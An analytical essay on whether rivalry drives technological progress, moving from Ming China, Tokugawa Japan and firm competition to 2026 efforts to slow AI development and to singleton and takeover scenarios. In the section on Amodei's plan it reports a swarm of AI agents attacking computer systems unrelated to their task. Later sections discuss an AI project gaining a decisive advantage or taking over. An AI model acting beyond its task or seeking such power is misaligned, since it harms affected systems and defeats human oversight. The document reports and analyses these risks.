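The simulation splits the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to edge. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE. Hexagons with richer farmland are more likely to get into a border conflict, and the state with more farm output usually wins and annexes the contested hexagon. Mountains and extreme heat or cold make conquest harder, and hexagons on a state's border sometimes break away. The simulation advances in five-year steps until 1500 CE. The paper uses thirty runs because chance affects who wins each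 war.

The simulation's index of unity is the sum of the squares of each state's share of a region, which is 1 for a single empire and 0.2 for five equal states. China passed 0.5 after about 1,500 simulated years and ended close to 1. Europe was still at about 0.2 in 1500. China unified first because it had a large, fertile plain in the north, while mountains and seas separated several European regions of similar strength.

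Hoffman had objected to the geographical explanation because China is more mountainous than Europe. The authors reply that the location of the mountains matters more than their total area, since China's are mostly in the south and west, away from the northern plain. When they removed all the obstacles to conquest, Europe unified too, but a few centuries after China. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when they also made all farmland equally productive.

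The study explains Europe's division but doesn't address its inventions. Its simulations leave out improvements in military technology, and Europe still stays divided in them. This is good evidence that technology did not cause Europe's division. It doesn't show that division caused the technology, since the same geography could have encouraged invention in other ways. For example, a long, indented coastline is good for shipping and trade.

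### Chinese fleets and Japanese guns

A famous story from Ming China seems to show a united country giving up a technology that rivals would have forced it to keep. Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors sent seven huge fleets, most of them under the admiral Zheng He, to south-east Asia, India, Arabia and east Africa. The court then stopped paying for the voyages. It also restricted private overseas trade, and China had no comparable navy when Portuguese ships arrived in the 1510s. A Chinese admiral could not turn to another ruler for support, as Columbus could in Europe.

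Historians dispute how much China gave up. Zheng He's fleets were extremely expensive and displayed the emperor's power along routes that merchants already knew. Chinese shipbuilders kept making large trading vessels, smugglers ignored the restrictions, and the government legalised much of the private trade in 1567. The story that officials burned the records of the voyages comes from a much later anecdote. Scholars also disagree about the size of the largest ships, which may have been far smaller than those described in the official history.

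The Ming court also had rivals. The Mongols to the north captured an emperor in 1449, and the court put its money into armies and walls. A review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, reports that he gives little weight to China's turn inwards but stresses low taxes and the nomad threat, which left less to spend on navies. On that account, rivalry helped to end the voyages because China's most dangerous enemies had no ships.

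Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and local warlords soon used them with great skill. Hoffman writes that the Japanese discovered volley fire, in which ranks of soldiers take turns shooting and reloading, about twenty years before Europeans did. After the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, took power in 1603, Japanese firearms stopped improving for more than two centuries. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the case famous and described Japan as a country that had returned to the sword.

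The historian Conrad Totman corrected this account, and Hoffman follows him. The shoguns disarmed ordinary people but never banned guns. They kept their own and required the lords to keep theirs. Better guns stopped appearing because the shoguns had run out of enemies. An earlier ruler's invasions of Korea in the 1590s had failed for lack of a strong navy, and building one would have cost more than a foreign conquest was worth. Japanese rulers still valued the martial arts, so a change in culture does not explain the halt.

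Japan is the best historical example of unity stopping progress in a technology, and it happened without anyone deciding to stop. The halt lasted until foreign powers could reach Japan easily. American warships arrived in 1853, and within fifteen years Japanese lords were fighting each other with imported rifles and steamships.

The stagnation was also limited to weapons and a few related fields, because peace removed only one of the reasons to invent. Japanese scholars studied Dutch books on medicine and astronomy, and in 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, four decades before Western surgeons adopted ether.

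### Inventive empires and stagnant rivals

Song China (960–1279) is the hardest case for the view that invention requires political division. At its height, one government ruled around 100 million people. Craftsmen invented movable type, officials published the first known formulas for gunpowder, and sailors began to steer by magnetic compass. Iron production grew enormously, although historians disagree about the figures. A central government could also spread a good idea by order. In 1012 the emperor had fast-ripening rice seed sent to drought-stricken provinces, where it helped farmers grow more food.

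But the Song had dangerous neighbours. The dynasty paid an annual tribute to the Khitan empire in the north after 1005, and in 1127 it lost northern China to the Jurchens from Manchuria. The threat gave the government a strong reason to develop gunpowder weapons, but it had much less to do with movable type or rice. The case therefore counts against the claim that inventors need several rulers to choose from, but it does not show what an empire without enemies would do. Hoffman suggests that China might have stayed divided and kept its lead in gunpowder if the Mongols had not conquered and reunited it.

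Some divided regions produced little innovation. Eighteenth-century India had rival states and lively markets for weapons, and south-east Asia had frequent wars. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues contrast Europe's medium-sized states with the tiny, fragile ones of south-east Asia. A state may need to be large enough to support research and secure enough for inventors to plan ahead. Within Europe, Germany and Italy were more divided than Britain in 1800 and industrialised later.

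The European thesis also fits the timing poorly. Europe had been divided for about a thousand years before it took a clear lead, and for much of that time it imported important inventions, including gunpowder, from Asia. Division may have helped only after printing, universities and ocean trade gave Europeans more to compete over. At best, the European record supports a conditional version of the speed claim, in which rivalry helps when states are strong enough to invest, ideas can cross borders, and there is something new to discover.

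### Competition among firms

Economists have more cases to study than historians do, because there are many industries but only a few continents. Economic theories disagree about whether market power encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that firms with some market power have more reason to innovate because they can expect to keep the profits. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product because it replaces one that was already profitable. If the old product earns 10 a year and the new one would earn 12, the monopolist gains only 2 a year by inventing it, while a newcomer would gain 12.

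Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, argue that competition encourages innovation among close rivals and discourages it among firms that have fallen behind. Suppose two equally advanced firms earn 4 each when competition is mild and 1 each when it is fierce, and that either would earn 6 by pulling ahead. Fierce competition raises the gain from innovating from 2 to 5. But a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing would gain 4 by catching up under mild competition and only 1 under fierce competition. As competition intensifies, the gap between leaders and followers also tends to widen, which leaves more industries with a discouraged laggard.

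The paper tested this on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in seventeen industries, from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how small profits were relative to sales. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell, peaking near the typical industry's level of competition.

According to their main estimates, innovation is highest when profits are about 5% of sales. An industry with a 10% margin would produce about 64% as much patented innovation as it would at the peak, and one with no margin about 56%. Because innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, they used privatisations, competition rulings and Europe's single market as outside sources of change in competition, and found that the curve kept its shape.

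Later work has weakened the result. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the data with different statistical methods and found the upside-down U again, but only because the analysis assumed the curve had the same shape in every industry. Gelman also doubts that patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied American manufacturers and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. Liebman and Reynolds (2018), in *Competitive Pressure, Innovation, and Trade Protection*, note that other studies have found relationships in both directions.

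Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) credits them with "having explained innovation-driven economic growth". Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) agrees that they deserved the prize but objects that nobody has fully explained such growth yet. The mixed evidence on firms supports that objection. It gives some support to the idea that a little competition is better than very little, but none to the idea that more is always better.

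### From kings and companies to AI powers

Two AI powers could be enough to create the kind of rivalry Hoffman describes. In his model, progress depends on having at least two rulers who are willing to fight, and adding more makes no important difference. The two powers might also meet his other conditions, since they would be competing for a large prize, could afford to spend heavily, and would be using a young technology with plenty of room for improvement.

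Rival AI developers might find it harder to copy each other than European states did. European armies learned from their enemies through spies, mercenaries and an open market in weapons, and European scholars published to win fame. AI developers can keep their methods secret and sell access to a system without revealing how it works. If secrecy held, each side would have to repeat the other's discoveries, and the weaker one might fall too far behind to compete. Researchers who changed employers would still carry ideas with them, unless governments stopped them from leaving.

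A dissenting AI researcher would also have fewer places to go than a seventeenth-century philosopher, who needed little more than a desk, a printer and a modest income. Training the most capable systems takes an enormous amount of computing power, which few organisations can supply. However, an idea that a researcher can test on a small system is much easier to take elsewhere.

The stakes are also very different. Hoffman notes that between 1500 and 1790 no major European monarch lost the throne through defeat in a foreign war. Kings who lost could therefore copy the winner and fight again, and the competition continued for centuries. A power that won a decisive strategic advantage through AI could end the competition with a single victory. Japan's civil war is a closer parallel, because its warlords improved their guns quickly until one side won, after which nobody had much reason to improve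 them.

The findings about firms apply best to AI companies that operate under one legal system. Patents and courts help a company profit from its inventions, and a company that falls behind can close or change its business. A government that fears attack cannot drop out of the competition, so it may keep paying for research long after a company would have given up. The discouragement that Aghion and colleagues found among lagging firms may therefore be weaker among states. Their data also come from industries with ordinary profit margins, so they are weak evidence about a world with only one developer.

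None of the united countries in this history was a singleton. The Song and the Ming had enemies on their borders, and Tokugawa Japan was one country among many. Their records may overstate how inventive a singleton would be, because some of their inventions were responses to foreign threats. The records may also make stagnation look easier to reverse than it would be under a singleton. Japan caught up quickly by buying foreign ships and hiring foreign engineers, while a singleton that had neglected a technology would have to develop it by itself.

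AI could also change how invention works under a single ruler. Emperors depended on human inventors, who could be frightened into silence or might never get an education. A world authority with millions of AI researchers could assign some to challenge accepted ideas and others to pursue unlikely ones, reproducing some of the variety that Europe got from its many courts. No past empire could do that, so history is a poor guide to how fast such an authority could advance technology if it wanted to.

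## Attempts to slow AI among competing companies and countries, 2025–2026

Past empires and arms treaties are only indirect evidence of how rivals would behave with AI. More direct evidence came in 2026, when several people leading the AI race said publicly that they wanted to be able to slow down, and a few companies and governments took small steps toward that. Those steps are the closest thing so far to a real test of the claim that competition keeps technology advancing.

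### Asking for the means to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

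The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible. They did not yet ask anybody to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought that such tools would work only if countries adopted them together and that a bad version could make things worse.

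John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly because he thought it would help establish common knowledge. Everyone would know that people at rival companies saw a possible need to coordinate, and would know that the others knew it too. If rivals mainly need to trust one another before they hold back, a public statement by senior staff at several of them provides a little reassurance.

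The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence that they could not resist it, because anyone who profits from a race has a reason to say that competition left them no choice.

### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

In September 2026, Amodei published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet.

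By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and giving outsiders enough time to confirm it. He did not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
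2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the second needs the agreement of its American competitors, and the third also needs China's.

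Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both responded favourably to a competitor's plan. Such praise commits a company to very little. Later that month Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on 29 September the company also launched a range of products meant to make its AI more capable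 and independent.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei was more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first argument concerns competition. If he believes the other two, Anthropic might well continue even if it had no rivals, so its refusal to stop is not good evidence that rivalry makes stopping impossible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

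He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment.

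Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether any other company would follow its example.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticises him for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. The difference between the two waits, 46 to 76 days per model, roughly indicates how much extra delay Anthropic thinks it cannot accept alone. The estimate is rough because Amodei described the shorter wait as a small first step, and a company trying something new might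 start low anyway.

A company's progress can also speed up while it is exercising restraint. A few weeks before the November essay, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Progress might have been even faster without Anthropic's restraint.

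### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, has built a mathematical model of how AI could speed up AI research. Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate the effects of Amodei's measures. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

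*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a stricter measure, which would limit companies from January 2027 to using at most 15% of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable. The milestone here is the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
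|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
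| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Only the cap comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of fast progress. Lifland assumed that the 60–90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply separately to every small improvement to a model. He calls these assumptions generous.

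The six-week delay to pretraining has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can continue their other research and improve their methods in the meantime, and the new model can benefit from what they learn. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate.

Researchers can also keep using the previous model during a waiting period, and it is nearly as good. If a new model would make research *r* times as fast, the work done during a wait of *w* days would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new model, so the wait delays the company's research by *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait causes a 7-day delay and a 60-day wait causes a 30-day delay. If it makes research only 25% faster, the delays are 2.8 and 12 days.

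These losses add up over several generations of models. If four models each doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait for each would cause a total delay of 120 days, which happens to be close to Gould and Bostock's much more careful estimate. Häggström gets 84 days for the 14-day wait by assuming six generations and no progress during each wait. He considers both assumptions optimistic.

The formula works only while each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. If AI could design its own successor in a few days, the wait would limit the pace. Amodei seems to have this case in mind when he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction in check. The wait would slow progress most when progress was fastest, so a short wait could matter more later than it does now.

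### Limiting the ingredients of research

Larsen and Dean argue that a measure can slow AI only if it reduces the resources that go into development, such as computing power or labour, or makes developers use them less efficiently. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company might find this easier to accept than leaving its chips idle, because customers pay for the computing power they use.

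The companies would have to log every job their chips ran, classify each one and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Classifying the jobs would probably be the hardest part. Larsen and Dean admit they have no precise definition of capabilities research, and some safety work also makes models more capable. A company could cheat by misreporting some of its jobs or failing to declare some of its chips.

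A company that caps the share of its computing power used for capabilities research can still increase the amount it uses, because its total computing power grows. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, assumes growth of about 180% a year. At that rate, a company that cut the share from 64% to 15% would return to its original amount in about 17 months. Larsen and Dean do not expect a year's delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

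All these estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research works. ronbodkin adapted the AI Futures model to allow for work whose value is hard to measure. In the adapted model, nearly all white-collar work is automated in June 2027 if AI's judgement about such work improves as fast as its judgement about which small experiments will succeed on a larger scale, and in February 2029 if it improves much more slowly. This 20-month difference is longer than any delay in the table. Lifland's figures broadly agree with Gould and Bostock's, but both come from the same group's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other.

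### What governments did

In 2025, American politics was moving towards fewer rules on AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's account of an attempt that year to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal law. Amodei publicly opposed the attempt.

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take an advanced AI model off the market almost overnight. On the 12th, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Siddiqui's *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (2026), officials worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards, that let users search software for security flaws. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and also affected competing models such as GPT-5.5.

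Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that the government first relaxed the order to let trusted American organisations use Mythos, then dropped most of the restrictions. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says this happened after more safeguards were added. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

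The order restricted the use of Anthropic's models but did not forbid the company to develop better ones, and its competitors could keep selling their models. It is strong evidence that a government can overrule an AI company within its borders, whatever the commercial pressure. It is much weaker evidence on whether governments can restrain each other. Rivalry between countries was part of the reason for the order, which was meant to keep a powerful tool away from foreigners.

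On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the AI chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room for future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

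The accord therefore did more to promote inspection than restraint. If rivals later agreed to slow down, outside evaluators could help them trust one another. Amodei noted that the accord recommended steps similar to the first part of his plan, but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies had already accepted responsibility for safety.

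The United States and China also have a new hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomes it in his November essay, citing a September White House fact sheet on a Chinese state visit. The hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either may build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the treaty that ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

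### How far ahead the leaders are

A country that slows down alone can do so safely only while its lead lasts. According to ABC News, Amodei estimates that the American companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months if all its research stopped, and much less if most of it continued. A complete six-week stop would use up about 70% of a two-month lead over an American competitor.

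The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American ones. Their makers cannot recall them, so if the United States paused, people elsewhere with enough chips could keep using them and training them further. A US pause would therefore only delay the spread of new capabilities.

By Amodei's figures, the United States could not count on staying ahead if it took an extra year or two to develop AI, unless it also slowed China down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei relies more on restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

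Restricting a rival may make it less willing to sign a treaty. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%, but both agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be needed. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China and keep the export controls. The controls might give American negotiators something to trade, but only if the United States would be willing to relax them.

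### Plans for a longer stop

Nobody tried to halt AI development in 2026. Rivals delayed some work and submitted to some inspection while they competed, but those steps were much too limited to test whether they could stop. The absence of an attempt is weaker evidence that rivals cannot stop than a failed attempt would have been, because several of the people in charge did not want to stop.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called in November for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6–12 months.

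Lifland sets out a sequence in which the United States moves first by pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The AI Futures Project calls this fallback Plan B.

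Kokotajlo's group published Plan A, the kind of deal it most wants governments to reach, under the title *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was instead a forecast that followed the most likely course of events at each point.

Lifland would also accept Plan S, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty's limits on computing by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners used them. The treaty would limit training to 10^24 computational operations, well below what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition considered safe.

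Neither plan is meant to stop development permanently. Lifland aims to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and MIRI's draft concerns only the *premature* creation of superintelligence. A successful deal of this kind would show that rivals can stop for years, which is more than many people expect, but it would not show whether they could stop permanently.

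Amodei objects to a pause partly because of China and partly because it would delay AI's benefits. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. His disagreement with Lifland depends largely on how hard alignment is. A slowdown within the democracies might be enough if alignment takes a year or two of careful work, but no lead would be long enough if it takes decades.

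Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sees less conflict between safety and speed. At the White House he said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." This is true of products whose faults customers can see, since buyers will avoid unreliable ones, but it is less convincing for dangers that customers cannot detect or that fall mainly on other people. Nvidia would also have reason to dislike MIRI's treaty, because developers barred from large training runs might buy fewer chips.

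Karpf objects to letting AI companies decide how to slow themselves down. He thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public when the September essay appeared. A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, unlike a bank, whose supervisors get their power from the law. Karpf also suspects that poorly paid evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. Amodei's proposed legislation would partly answer his objection to self-regulation by requiring outside evaluators at every leading company and letting the government block dangerous training runs.

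Karpf's argument also bears on how much competition can excuse. Companies under one government do not have to trust each other to slow down, because a law can bind them all at once, as the June order bound Anthropic. The pressure not to slow down alone therefore explains what individual companies do much better than it explains what a country does. No such law exists between countries, so the no-stopping claim is strongest there.

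Häggström thinks companies should stop without waiting for a law or a treaty. He compares developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei replies to this kind of argument that a careful company at the front can lead the others to adopt safer practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in those practices.

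Both men are predicting how competitors would react. If Anthropic stopped completely, its staff and customers might move to OpenAI and the race might hardly slow. Its decision might also frighten governments into acting, as supporters of a unilateral stop hope. No leading AI company has yet stopped, so neither prediction has been tested.

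## Whether a multipolar world would last

The claim that rivals cannot stop technology from advancing holds only while there are rivals. If advanced AI let one power win as completely as one side did in Japan's civil war, the winner would no longer face competitive pressure to keep inventing and could continue or stop as it liked.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005, he thought this more likely true than not. One of his reasons is that political units have grown larger over history, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and then nation states, which now belong to regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues for long enough, it will end with a single unit that includes everyone.

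The trend toward larger political units is less steady than this suggests. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. Consolidation could also stop at two or three blocs. Outside enemies encouraged many past mergers, but there would be no outside enemy to encourage the last remaining blocs to merge into one.

Bostrom also expects technology to make a world authority easier to establish. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI could all help, though cryptography might make a highly centralised authority harder to establish. Public support for a singleton could grow if people came to believe that nothing else could prevent arms races and similar dangers. Both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars.

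The hypothesis depends on how long singletons last as well as how easily they form. Suppose a divided world has a 10% chance of uniting each century, and a united world has a 1% chance of breaking up. Over a very long period, the world would be united about 91% of the time. If both chances were 10%, it would be united only half the time. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough security technology might last forever, in which case it would need to form only once.

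However, the hypothesis has no deadline. Rivals could compete for thousands of years, perhaps until technology reached maturity, and Bostrom would still be right if a singleton formed afterwards. The argument about competition depends on whether a singleton forms before technology matures.

### How the first AGI project could become a world government

The quickest route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence will gain such an advantage. According to this doctrine, once AI systems do most AI research, even a small lead grows until nobody can close it, and the leader then uses its AI to invent weapons and defences that make its rivals' forces useless.

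Whether a small lead becomes a large one depends on how fast AI is improving. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every *d* months, a leader that is *l* months ahead is 2^(*l*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if ability doubles every month. The follower is six months behind in both cases, but the leader could do far more in that time in the second case.

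Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how this could produce an unplanned world government. The developers of the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI soon led to superintelligence, the board would control systems far more capable than anyone else's. It might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and sabotage competing AI projects. The board could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

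This scenario assumes that the developers can control what they build. It also depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how much the project relies on outsiders such as chip suppliers. Forethought says only that nobody can rule out very fast, long-lasting progress concentrated in one project. That possibility is a good reason to prepare for the scenario, though it gives little reason to expect it.

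Forethought would prefer a coalition of democratic countries to run the project, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. But a coalition might include the entire chip supply chain, which would make it harder for outsiders to stop than a single country. Forethought suggests giving the coalition only an interim constitution, which its members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. It also wants outsiders to receive large benefits and believable promises that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, outsiders might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

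### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might gain a decisive advantage without threatening anyone, by growing faster than the others. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that this could happen if AI and robots could do all the work. An economy could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output in turn. Growth could speed up as the economy got larger, whereas today's growth rate is fairly steady.

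For example, suppose an economy's output *Y* grows according to d*Y*/d*t* = 0.1*Y*², so doubling its output doubles its growth rate. If it starts at *Y*₀, its output after *t* years is *Y*₀/(1 − 0.1*Y*₀*t*). The table shows two such economies, with starting outputs of 1.2 and 1.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
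| 8.3 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 |

If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 1.2. With accelerating growth, the ratio barely changes for four years and then rises extremely fast. Under the formula, the larger economy would become infinite after eight years and four months, so real growth would have to slow before then. If it slowed early enough, the smaller economy could catch up.

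The example also assumes that no technology or trade crosses the border. If the two economies instead shared everything, so that the growth rate of each depended on their combined output, they would stand at 10 and 8.3 after four years, and the ratio would still be 1.2. The larger economy would need more than seven years to reach 10 by itself, so cutting off its partner to pull ahead would delay it by more than three years.

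Davidson accepts that trade changes the argument, because the United States produces about 25% of the world's output and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable gain from AI would take the United States alone to about 70%.

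Stopping rivals from copying new technology would be much harder. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Their systems might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks this would most likely happen through a coalition that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

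Members of such a coalition might hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them, and a single country could forbid its regions from breaking away.

A company would start much further behind. Even with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery, it would be competing with about $400 trillion of productive capital elsewhere. To exceed that, its machinery would have to double every month for nine months. Davidson considers this unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

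A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than any rival still confined to Earth. Without those resources, the leader's technology would stop improving once it reached the limits of what is possible, and other countries could catch up.

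### Why power might stay divided

People who expect power to stay divided point to the narrow leads in AI. The best American and Chinese systems are usually less than a year apart, and training a new model often takes three to six months. A leader six months ahead could finish only one or two more generations before its rival reached the leader's starting point. Faster training would allow more generations, but chips, power stations and data centres take months or years to build, no matter how intelligent their designer is.

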